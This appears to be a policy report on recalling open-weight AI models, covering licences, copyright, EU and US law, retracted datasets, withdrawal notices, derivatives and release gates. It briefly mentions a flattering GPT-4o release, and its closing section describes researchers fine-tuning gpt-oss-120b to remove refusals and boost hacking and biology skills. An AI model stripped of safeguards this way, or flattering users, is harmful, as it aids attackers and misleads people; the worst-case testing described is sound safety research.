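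This argument is reasonable, but the download data support it only weakly. Longpre and colleagues ranked the models that appeared on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 by their share of downloads. Two re-uploads of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway had deleted at the start of that period, came second and fifth, with 2.4% and 1.1%. Together they had more downloads than DeepSeek-R1, which ranked first with 2.8%. Some of these downloads were probably automated, but deletion clearly hadn't made Stable Diffusion 1.5 obscure.

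However, those copies had recognizable names, and Hugging Face wasn't trying to remove them. A celebrity model called "Test model" and findable only through an archive must be less visible to casual users. None of these studies compares downloads of the same models before and after the ban, so the size of the drop in downloads is unknown.

Wang and colleagues found that models on the archive site averaged 23,023 downloads, against 1,549 on Civitai and 699 on Hugging Face. This gap doesn't show that banning a model makes it more popular, because the archive collects models from other sites and may count their earlier downloads, and volunteers are more likely to save popular models. A few very high counts can also distort an average, and one model in the survey had 19 million downloads.

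Extra effort is also a weaker barrier where people share what they make. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, people without technical skills posted photographs and asked others to make the images. A small group did most of this work, and the most prolific member made 780 images and videos in about six weeks. Removing a model from Hugging Face doesn't stop these requests from being filled if someone on the board has kept a copy.

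Removing models of celebrities also doesn't protect everyone. Cui and colleagues found that about 56% of the fake sexual images and videos on the board depicted people who weren't celebrities. Users often made these from a single photograph with general image or video models, so platforms had no model of the victim to remove.

Removal helps much more when it is fast. Suppose people upload a new copy every ten days on average, at random times, and the platform takes two days to remove each one. On average 0.2 copies will be online at any moment, and about 82% of the time there will be none, so a casual user would usually fail to find the model. If removal takes 30 days, the average rises to three copies, and the model will be unavailable only about 5% of the time. A casual user would then nearly always find it, even though the platform still removes every copy.

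Cui and colleagues recommend that platforms concentrate on preventing harmful models from being published, because deleting them afterward works poorly. Platforms could start with models that another platform has already banned, since checking uploads against a shared list of hashes would take little effort. Uploaders could evade the check by altering every file, but people using the archive could then no longer look up a copy by its original hash or confirm that it was genuine.

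## What licences and laws let anyone demand

A platform can remove a model that breaks the platform's rules. A developer needs a legal right to force a removal or make users delete their copies, and many developers give up that right when they publish the weights. Governments have wider powers, but most of these apply to companies, which are much easier to find than copies of the weights.

### Licenses that last forever

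A license sets out what other people may do with a model. Many developers of open-weight models use Apache 2.0, which was written for software. *Apache License 2.0* (2004), as reproduced by SPDX, gives every user a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable copyright license" to copy, change and distribute the work. A separate patent license ends only for someone who files a lawsuit claiming that the work infringes a patent.

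A developer that withdraws an Apache-licensed model can therefore demand very little from the people who have it. Anyone who passes on a copy must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark any files they have changed. They may use the developer's name to describe where the model came from, but they get no other right to its trademarks. Users can't demand much either, because the developer supplies the model "as is" and accepts almost no liability for it.

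The MIT license is shorter than Apache 2.0 and just as permissive. Z.ai chose it in August 2026 for GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller of two new models, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the consultancy noze. The MIT text doesn't specify whether the developer can revoke its permission, which leaves slightly more room for argument than Apache 2.0 does. But it gives no grounds for revocation, and a court would probably sympathize with a company that had relied on the license to build a product.

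Z.ai's licence for the full-size GLM-5.3 keeps the MIT terms almost word for word and adds one condition. A company that sells access to models must pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially if its group earns more than $10 billion in any 12 months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition gives Z.ai some influence, but only over the biggest cloud companies.

### Licenses with conditions

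Meta keeps stronger rights over its Llama models. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* lets Meta end the agreement with a user who breaks any of its terms, and that user must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". The Llama 3.2 licence uses the same wording. Meta can demand deletion only after a breach, so if it withdrew Llama 4 because of a fault in the model, users who had followed the terms could keep using it.

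Meta has also acted against derivatives. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that Heretic, a free software project, removed all its Llama derivatives after receiving a legal notice on Meta's behalf. The project could remove only the copies it controlled, whatever the notice's legal basis.

OpenRAIL licenses combine broad, Apache-style permission with a list of forbidden uses, according to the RAIL Initiative, which promotes them. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must impose the same restrictions on the next user. Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 under one such license, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), which forbids harassment and the exploitation of minors, among other things. But its copyright grant is also irrevocable, and it has no clause like Meta's that requires a violator to delete the model.

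The closest this license comes to a recall is a sentence in clause 7: "You shall undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model." According to the RAIL Initiative, the clause came from BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM. Its members were thinking of a critical failure that a new version would fix. Some complained that the wording could oblige users to pay for every update, even a worse one, and the later OpenRAIL++-M license dropped the requirement.

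The duty to update didn't help much when Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, because Runway deleted the model without offering a newer version. Stability AI had published later models, but it isn't obvious that another company's release counts as the latest version of this one.

Clause 7 also reserves the developer's right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise". A later OpenRAIL license in ScanCode LicenseDB, a collection of license texts, uses much the same words. With ordinary weights, the developer has no technical way to exercise this right over a file on someone else's computer.

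### WizardLM-2 and its Apache license

Alpindale's mirror of WizardLM-2 on Hugging Face lists the license as Apache 2.0. If that license is valid, it lets alpindale keep distributing the weights and companies keep selling access to the model, and Microsoft can't revoke that permission. Microsoft could object if a seller implied that Microsoft still endorsed the model, but not if the seller only stated that Microsoft researchers had made it.

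Microsoft's best argument would be that the license never took effect. Apache 2.0 defines the licensor as the copyright owner or someone the owner has authorized, and Microsoft could argue that the WizardLM team wasn't authorized because it had skipped a required test. But the team had published models before, so outsiders had good reason to think it was allowed to, and courts often hold a company to what its staff appear to have authority to do. In its apology, the team described the missed test and promised a new release, but didn't say that the license was void. The argument would also be harder to make now than in April 2024, because the best-known mirror is still up after more than two years.

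It is also unclear whether Apache 2.0 can cover weights. The RAIL Initiative warns that open-source licenses cover source and binary code, but not models. This wouldn't help Microsoft much. If copyright doesn't protect weights, alpindale needs no copyright license to share them. If it does, "Apache 2.0" on the model's card is good evidence that the team meant to let people copy the model.

### Does copyright cover weights?

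No court appears to have decided whether copyright protects a model's weights. The argument for protection is that a development team chooses the training data, designs the network and decides when to stop training, and these choices shape the weights. The argument against is that software calculates the billions of numbers, and nobody chooses any particular one or could say what most of them do.

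In March 2025 a US appeals court confirmed that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The case concerned a picture whose owner credited it entirely to an AI system, so it doesn't settle how much human direction model weights need to qualify for copyright.

A developer could instead rely on the licence as a contract, which can bind the people who accept it even without copyright. This is harder to enforce against someone who got the file from a torrent and never accepted anything. Meta tries to cover such people by having its Llama agreement start on either acceptance or "access to the Llama Materials", but a court might not enforce terms that a person had never seen. Trade secret law offers little help once the weights are public, because it depends on secrecy.

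### The LLaMA leak

Meta used its copyright claim in March 2023, after the first LLaMA weights leaked. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023), a 4chan user called llamanon had posted torrents of the 7-billion and 65-billion-parameter versions. Meta had never licensed the general public to copy these files, so no irrevocable licence limited its claim.

On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act against llama-dl, a repository with a script for downloading the leaked weights. The Act, a US law, shields platforms from liability for their users' infringement if they promptly remove material after a valid notice.

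GitHub applied the notice to llama-dl and every copy that other users had made of it, 403 repositories in all. It said it included the copies because the network had more than 100 repositories and Meta had alleged that all or most of the copies infringed to the same extent as the original. These were mainly copies of a short script, and the weights were elsewhere, so the takedown was less significant than it sounds.

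GitHub didn't have to decide whether copyright covers weights. If an uploader disputes a takedown notice, the platform generally restores the material unless the complainant sues. A developer with an untested copyright claim can therefore get many copies removed from a platform, as long as the uploaders don't dispute the notices.

The notice did not lead to a court ruling on the weights, and the torrent never depended on GitHub. That July, Meta published Llama 2 under a license that allowed most commercial use, so most people had little reason to look for the leaked model after that.

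A demand to take down a model can rest on a shaky claim. Soon after Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove it, calling it a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property. Hugging Face had not yet received a formal legal request but flagged the repository as disputed, as julien-c explained in *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach.

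Stability AI then withdrew its request. One commenter in the thread said that version 1.5 was built on earlier versions whose licence already let people make and share derivatives. If so, Stability AI had already given up the right it was trying to enforce.

### Withdrawal and recall in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies regardless of who owns a model. Article 3 defines a withdrawal as any measure that aims to stop an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after deployers have received it. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't count as deployers, so a hobbyist's private copy seems to fall outside the definition of a recall.

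Those definitions cover AI systems, meaning working products, while Article 93 covers general-purpose models. It lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's supply, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may hold talks with the provider first. If the provider doesn't comply, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

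Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026, so both should be in force in December 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

If the Commission asked for the recall of a model that people had already copied abroad, the provider could delete its own repositories, ask Hugging Face and ModelScope to remove mirrors, and write to every company it knew was selling access. It could also publish the files' hashes and a warning, and offer business users a replacement, but it could not make someone in Brazil delete a torrented copy.

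The words "aims to" mean that a recall is an attempt to get the files back, which may fail. The Commission could reasonably fine a provider that did nothing, but it would have a much weaker case against one that had tried everything in its power and failed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models that covers European regulation, argues more broadly that current governance frameworks aren't equipped for the risks these models pose.

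### American export controls

US export controls limit what people may send to foreign countries or foreign nationals. They have long excluded most software and technology that is freely available to the public, which makes them hard to apply to published weights.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which controlled exports of the most powerful models' weights. The rule exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, even if their training had used more than the threshold of 10^26 operations. Restricting those closed models would have achieved little, because foreign buyers could download a better model for free. In May 2025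 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

The June 2026 order to Anthropic relied on export controls instead. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a 2018 law that allows interim controls on technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets the Commerce Department inform a particular person that specific exports need a license. Commerce could presumably send a similar letter to a developer about to publish weights, but a letter sent the day after publication would restrain hardly anyone except the developer. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) similarly concludes that, once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

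The Entity List has the same limitation. It restricts Americans from sending controlled goods or technology to named foreign organizations without a license, but downloading an organization's model weights sends it practically nothing. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, is on the list, as the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) notes in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, yet anyone can download its weights. By 2 September, eight days after release, GLM-5.3 had 94,403 downloads and its Flash version 441,348, according to noze.

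### The proposals of 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration considered several ways to limit the use of Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). These included putting more Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, writing supply-chain rules against their models, and issuing a security advisory. Another was to let US companies host the models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all of these plans, but interest revived in July 2026 after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.

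The administration then discussed imposing sanctions and barring US cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers. It backed off after an outcry in Silicon Valley, according to New York Times reporting summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open-weight models* reports that the White House preferred banning specific models to banning all of them.

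Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that nothing in the government's voluntary framework for testing new models restricts open models after release. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of mid-October, the government had not added the Chinese companies to the Entity List over claims that they had trained on American models' outputs. It described a narrower response that included bans on government purchases.

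Members of Congress have proposed more general powers. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A power to block could be very effective if the government used it before publication. A power to shut down suits hosted models, but with downloaded weights the government would have to find and shut down each operator separately.

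None of the measures the administration discussed would delete existing copies of Kimi K3's weights. A cloud ban could force an American company to stop serving the model, and a purchasing rule could keep it out of federal agencies. Someone with the weights on a private server would be unaffected unless a new law also prohibited keeping or running them.

### The case for restrictions and the case against

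The House committee argues for acting early. It compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove the equipment. The committee thinks AI will be harder to remove, because a company can download, adapt and rename a model, then build it into other products without saying where it came from. One group of the committee's recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running".

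The committee also fears misuse. It cites a report by an American AI developer that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyberattacks by itself, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It adds that anyone can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. In September and October 2026, somebody breached several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea. The committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

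Opponents reply that restrictions would mostly burden people who obey them. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* says that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that export controls would force developers to check users' identities, which would destroy open access and do little to prevent domestic misuse. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that open models should remain available so that defensive tools can spread.

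David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models, although OpenAI had signed a public letter supporting open models. The security concerns may still be valid, but the laboratories' commercial interest is a good reason to want evidence from someone else.

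A US ban would directly address the risk that American businesses will come to depend on Chinese models or build hidden faults into their products. These businesses have lawyers and auditors, and most would comply. The ban would do very little to prevent an attack like the one in South Korea, because the attacker can keep the file and has already decided to break the law.

Targeted bans are easier to defend than a blanket one, since models differ a great deal. In Z.ai's own tests on 869 hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 with a two-hour limit and Kimi K3 completed 36. But a targeted ban requires testing first, and many people will have downloaded the model by the time the results come in.

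Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but says their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. This seems more promising than a ban, because developers can do that work while they still have the only copy.

The US First Amendment may limit all of these plans. If weights count as speech, the government would find it harder to license or ban their publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

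### Who can be ordered to do what

| Who | Legal means | What an order could achieve | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | EU AI Act; US export-control letters | Deletion of official copies, a warning to users, a halt to later releases | Every copy in other hands |
| **Hosting platform** | Copyright notices; laws against illegal content | Removal of particular repositories and identical files | Torrents and platforms in other countries |
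| **Commercial host** | License terms; sanctions or supply-chain rules | An end to paid access | Hosts beyond the government's reach |
| **Individual holder** | Lawsuits over a license or copyright; criminal law | Deletion of known copies | Holders whom nobody can identify |

Commercial hosts are often the most useful target for a demand. They advertise what they run, they have customers and bank accounts, and few people can run the very largest models without renting hardware. Truth on the Market, which opposes export controls, also says that firms providing access are often in the best position to act. Targeting hosts works less well for small models, which anyone with a decent laptop can run.

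An order against an individual requires a name and evidence. A copyright owner who wins in a US court can ask for the destruction of infringing copies, but copying an Apache-licensed model like WizardLM-2 would probably not be infringement.

A legislature can go further and make it illegal to possess a file, whatever its license says. In February 2025 the British government announced plans to make it a crime to possess AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. Such a law is easiest to justify for a model with no lawful purpose, and would be much harder to defend for Stable Diffusion 1.5, since most of its users probably make ordinary pictures.

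## Limiting the harm from copies that stay in use

Most people who still run a withdrawn model probably mean no harm, and many would replace it if they knew what was wrong with it. The developer can't remove these users' copies, but it can leave the model's page up with a notice, identify the faulty files, publish a corrected version, alert people who redistribute the model, and keep control of the old name.

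These steps do very little to prevent deliberate misuse. Someone who downloaded VibeVoice to imitate a stranger's voice would not install a version that refuses to do so. The steps work best for faults that users also want fixed, such as wrong answers or insecure code.

### Retracted datasets

Researchers have studied what happens to withdrawn datasets more closely than what happens to withdrawn models. The comparison is fair because anyone can copy a public dataset and build on the copy.

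DukeMTMC was a set of recordings from eight surveillance cameras on Duke University's campus, showing people who had not agreed to take part. It went offline on 2 June 2019, after a report in the Financial Times. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) notes that the dataset and its derivatives were still free to download the next year and scientists were still publishing work based on them.

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite DukeMTMC or one of two face datasets. Microsoft had retracted one of the face datasets, MS-Celeb-1M. According to the summary in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), published papers used retracted datasets hundreds of times in the months after the datasets were withdrawn. Some researchers may have finished their experiments before the retraction, because peer review is slow. But *Multimodal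 datasets* (2021) reported that researchers were still using retracted datasets about two years after DukeMTMC went offline.

People got the data from file-sharing sites and from datasets derived from it. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reports that MS-Celeb-1M stayed on Academic Torrents, where downloads continued. Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* counts at least 20 new datasets that incorporate Labeled Faces in the Wild.

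Many users may not have known they should stop. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) looked at seven withdrawn datasets and found nothing relevant in their licenses. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* adds that people ignore the warnings on datasets, and that derivatives lose those warnings altogether. Researchers also have a good reason to want old data, because new methods are easier to compare with earlier ones when they all use the same test.

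Use of a withdrawn dataset may eventually fall. An early count found 21 GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal, while *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* found only four in December 2022. The later count may have missed some because it relied on Google, after GitHub's own search had turned up no machine learning projects that used the data.

*Multimodal datasets* calls retracting a dataset "often the path of least resistance" and argues that it does little about the underlying problems. It recommends a stricter license instead, partly so that researchers can still examine the data. A developer could make a similar compromise by giving researchers gated access to a faulty model, although this wouldn't affect anyone who already had a copy.

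### The withdrawal notice

Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021) found no standard procedure for retiring a dataset. In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, they propose one that covers the risks, ways to reduce the impact and a process for appeals.

EDI, an archive of environmental data, explains in *Deprecating a Data Package* that it puts a prominent notice on a deprecated package's page and removes the page from its search index. New users are then unlikely to come across the data, but anyone with a direct link can still reach it. EDI removes data completely only in extreme circumstances.

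A model's developer could do the same for a minor fault. For a serious one, it could take down the weights but leave the page up. Programs that download from that address would still fail, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but anyone who visited the page to see why would find an explanation.

The notice should give file hashes, so that people can tell whether they have the faulty version under another name. Because hashes identify only exact copies, it also needs a test that people can run on compressed or retrained versions. Here is a notice for an imaginary model called Heron-8B:

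In a notice posted on 3 March and updated on 10 March, the developers of Heron-8B 1.0 asked people to stop using it for medical text because it sometimes moves the decimal point when it summarizes a table of drug doses. It did this in 41 of 1,000 test tables, but the developers don't know of anyone who came to harm. The fault affects their full weights (SHA-256 beginning 7c1e94) and their 4-bit version (beginning b20f3a), and the complete hashes are in hashes.txt. Heron-3B passed the same test. Version 1.1 made the mistake in 2 of 1,000 new tables, and programs that use the model's address without specifying a revision will now download it. Its summaries are slightly shorter, so the developers recommend testing it before relying on it. They advise users who can't switch to turn off summaries of medical tables and have someone check the old ones. They ask anyone who made a model from version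 1.0 to assume that it has the fault until it passes dose_test.csv, and to copy the notice to their own page. The developers will keep the page and the name, and they plan to post the next update on 17 March.

The notice says what to do about old summaries because a new version won't correct them. It reports results on new tables because a developer can accidentally train a model to pass one particular test. It also says that version 1.1 still occasionally makes the mistake, which a hospital would need to know.

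Publishing this much detail would be unwise for some faults. If a model gives good instructions for a cyberattack, people could use a public test file to learn how to misuse every old copy. The developer could instead describe the problem in general terms and send the test privately to companies that host the model.

### Dependent software and corrected versions

Programmers often build an open model into their software by putting its name in the code. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 such projects on GitHub through 4,988 releases.

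In 14.4% of 2,814 comparisons between successive releases, the code changed which models it named or where it used them. The projects changed their ordinary software libraries in 38.1%. Nearly 89% of the changes to models were additions. Only 37 of the 451 series of releases ever removed a model or one of its uses, while 160 removed a library.

The programmers seldom changed models because of something the model's developer had done. Of the 328 changes they explained, only 39 were responses to outside events such as an update, an incompatibility or a new access rule. By comparison, in a smaller sample of library changes, compatibility problems alone accounted for 37 of the 60 that were explained. The projects were more active than most, so people maintaining neglected software probably respond even less often.

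Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *What do we know about Hugging Face?* that models on the platform turn over significantly faster than packages in traditional software registries. Programs that already use an old model mostly keep it, even as new ones arrive.

However, the GitHub study couldn't detect every update, because a developer can replace the weights at the same address, and a program may then get the new version without any change to its code. Programmers can prevent this by specifying an exact revision of the model, but Banyongrakkul and colleagues cite earlier research that found only 12% of projects do so, and they found a similar share in their own data. The other projects usually get the latest files when they download the model.

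Putting the corrected weights at the old address is probably the best way to spread a fix, because it reaches new installations even if nobody reads a notice. It doesn't reach projects that specify the old revision, computers that never check for updates, or anyone using a mirror.

A drawback of replacing a model's weights is that people can end up running a model they haven't tested. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, counted 524,419 changes to weight files across 52,227 language models. Only 3,471 models had a version number in their name. A developer that replaces weights should give the new ones a clear version number and keep the old revision available if that's safe, so that users can compare the two.

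Banyongrakkul and colleagues suggest that platforms publish information about retired models in a form that software can read, so that programming tools could warn people automatically. They also recommend that software developers keep an inventory of the models they use and what each one does. A company with such a list could check within minutes whether a notice applied to it.

### How flaws pass into derivatives

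A derivative usually starts with its parent's weights, including any flaws in them. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products rely on a few base models, an unresolved flaw can make them fail in related ways. Ajibode and colleagues traced the 52,227 models they studied to 299 base models, and the top 15 accounted for 85.8% of the total.

Further training sometimes removes a flaw by accident, but it can also make a model less safe. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. A derivative can therefore fail a safety test that its parent passed.

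Publishing a corrected model does not change the models people have already built from the faulty one. If the faulty weights are *W* and the correction is *D*, the developer publishes *W* + *D*. Somebody who has already trained the faulty model further has *W* + *T*, where *T* is the change from that training. They could try adding the correction to get *W* + *T* + *D*, but the two changes may interfere, so they would have to test the result.

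The work involved depends on how they made the derivative:

| Type of derivative | How its maker can adopt the fix | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Compress the corrected weights | Somebody has to do it again for every size |
| Adapter | Use it with the corrected weights | It may work less well with them |
| Retrained model | Repeat the training from the corrected weights | This needs the original data and computing power |
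| Merged model | Merge again with the corrected parent | This needs all the other parents and the settings |
| Model trained on another's answers | Generate new answers and train again | The maker may not realize that the flaw came from the answers |

Large repackagers can do the first job quickly because they already compress models routinely. Someone who retrained a model for a student project two years ago probably won't repeat the work, and may no longer have the data.

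### Telling hosts and tracing derivatives

The developer should first contact the repackagers and sellers that supply the most users. Because a few of them supply so many, a handful of messages could reach a large share of users, provided the recipients act.

Smaller derivatives are harder to find because many have no useful label. Ajibode and colleagues started with 196,211 language models and excluded 143,184, nearly three quarters, mostly because they couldn't identify a base model. For the rest, they relied mainly on a field in the settings file. This field typically contains the name of a family, such as Llama or BERT, so the developer can't use it to tell whether a derivative came from a faulty release or a sound one.

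Model names can also be misleading. Ajibode and colleagues describe an earlier tool that detects mismatches between a model's name and its design with 92.18% accuracy, but this is easier than identifying which version a model came from.

A developer can put a watermark in a model before releasing it. Casper and colleagues describe several kinds. Some add a hidden pattern to the output as the model runs, but users can switch off the software that does this. The developer can also train the model to respond to certain inputs in an unusual way, or make small changes across its weights that the developer can later recognize. Current watermarks for identifying a model's output can become undetectable when someone compresses, retrains, prunes or merges the model. Many people do these things for ordinary reasons, so a watermark may disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

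Researchers can also compare weights to judge whether two models are related. Models trained separately from random starting numbers should have unrelated weights, while a retrained model's weights usually still resemble its parent's. Statistical tests check for this resemblance between two models, and other methods reconstruct whole family trees.

Casper and colleagues say that testing whether two models are related takes little computation, but tracing the relationships among all the models on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. The methods have trouble with models merged from several parents, and with models trained on another model's answers that share none of its weights. A person can also disguise a model's origin. A newer method uses only a model's answers and may help where the models' designs differ.

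Casper and colleagues call for taking false positives and false negatives into account but give no error rates. Even low rates would matter on a platform with about 3.27 million models. Suppose 2,000 of them descend from a faulty release, and a test detects 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would correctly flag 1,980 models and wrongly flag about 32,700, so only about 6% of its warnings would be right. Limiting the search to models of the same design and size would remove most of the false alarms.

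A false positive does little harm if the developer only sends a message asking somebody to run a test, but it would do much more harm if the platform automatically deleted every model the test flagged.

### Keeping the old name

If a developer closes its account and the platform lets someone else register the name, the new owner could publish a different model at the old address. Programs that still use the address would download the new model, even if it contained malicious code like the reverse shell that researchers found on Hugging Face.

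Software that specifies an exact revision would normally get an error instead, because the new repository wouldn't contain that revision. But only 12% of projects do this, so most would depend on the platform's rules about old names.

Abandoned addresses are fairly rare, but there are many models. Ajibode and colleagues found that 95 of their 52,227 repositories, about one in 550, became unreachable during the study, perhaps because the owners had deleted or renamed them. The same share of today's listings would be about 5,900 repositories.

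A developer can avoid the problem by keeping its account open, even if the repository contains only a notice. It should also protect the account's password and decide who will look after the account if the company closes. This costs almost nothing and preserves the one address old users are likely to try.

### Signs that the response worked

An outsider can't count private copies but can check several things a month after a withdrawal, and again after a year:

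- The old address leads to a notice, and the developer still controls it.
- The most popular mirrors and derivatives link to the notice or have adopted the correction.
- Companies selling access pass the published test. This is better evidence than a version number on their website.
- Downloads of the corrected version have overtaken those of the faulty one, counting the large repackagers as well as the official page.
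- Fewer active projects on GitHub name the faulty version, using the same search each time.
- New reports of the fault have become rarer. This means little if users have no easy way to report it.

A fall in downloads is weak evidence that the response worked, because people move on from old models anyway. A better test is to compare the faulty model with one of similar age and popularity that was not withdrawn. If both lost half their downloads in a year, the notice probably had little effect on how many people used the faulty model, though it may still have helped those who kept it to use it more safely.

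## What to settle before weights are published

Because a developer can't take back published weights, its last check before publication has to catch faults that a host could deal with later.

A rough calculation shows how much harder that is. If tests miss a serious fault with probability *p*, and the fault then stays in use for *t* days, the expected exposure is *p* × *t* days. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for about five days, while people were still downloading WizardLM-2 more than two years after Microsoft deleted it. If tests of a hosted model miss 10% of serious faults and each lasts five days, the expected exposure is half a day. If a fault in published weights lasts two years, tests could miss only about 0.07% of serious faults to keep the expected exposure at half a day (0.5 / 730).

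The real difference is often smaller, because people move on to newer models. But nobody can show that a set of tests catches 99.93% of serious faults. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

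Developers can respond by testing more thoroughly and interpreting the results more cautiously. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because a host can reduce some of the risk through monitoring and access controls.

### The release gate

A developer first needs to decide who must approve a release, and how to prevent a premature upload like that of WizardLM-2.

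OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the worst-case tests of gpt-oss-120b. A group like this is an effective check only if it can still block the release a few days before launch. It helps if the members don't report to the people launching the product, and if they write down, before seeing any results, which ones would stop the release. Once a company has announced a date, its staff will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

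Developers seem to have published much less about how they technically block an upload, but the method can be simple. A company can let only a small release team, or an automated release program, write to its public accounts on Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope. Researchers put finished models in private storage, the reviewers approve particular files by their hashes, and the program publishes only those files. A researcher who forgot the rule and tried to upload a model would get an error message. Someone could still deliberately publish the weights from a personal account, so the company also has to limit who can copy them off its servers.

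Approving the exact files matters because a model can change between testing and release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports tests on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers judged similar in ability to the final one. Relying on tests of an earlier version is reasonable when the later adjustments are small, but late training can change a model a great deal. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved only the later training. noze reports that in Z.ai's own tests, the number of hacking tasks completed within a two-hour limit rose from 29 to 105, so approval of GLM-5.2 would not have justified approving GLM-5.3.

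Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, later training, design, tools or method of release. A change in the method of release is easy to overlook. If a company has hosted a model safely for six months, that is useful evidence, but it was gathered with filters and monitoring that most people who download the weights won't use.

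### Testing what others could make of the model

OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice in the summer of 2025. Chief executive Sam Altman first put off the planned June release because of a research result he called "unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). On 11 July, he delayed the launch planned for the following week to allow more safety tests, explaining that once weights are out, "they can’t be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

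Developers had usually tested whether an open-weight model refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that these tests cover only the released version, and that anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. They therefore tried to make the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b they could.

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and several million dollars to spend on computing, who could improve an existing model but not build one like it from scratch. They then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is trained to favor the ones that score well. To remove its refusals, they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on a general science test.

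For biology, the team let gpt-oss search the web while it trained on specialist questions. They had found that models were weakest at spotting mistakes in laboratory instructions, so they used another model, o3, to insert errors into real protocols for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, they gave gpt-oss a computer terminal and 264 practice challenges like those in security competitions, where players break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites with solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

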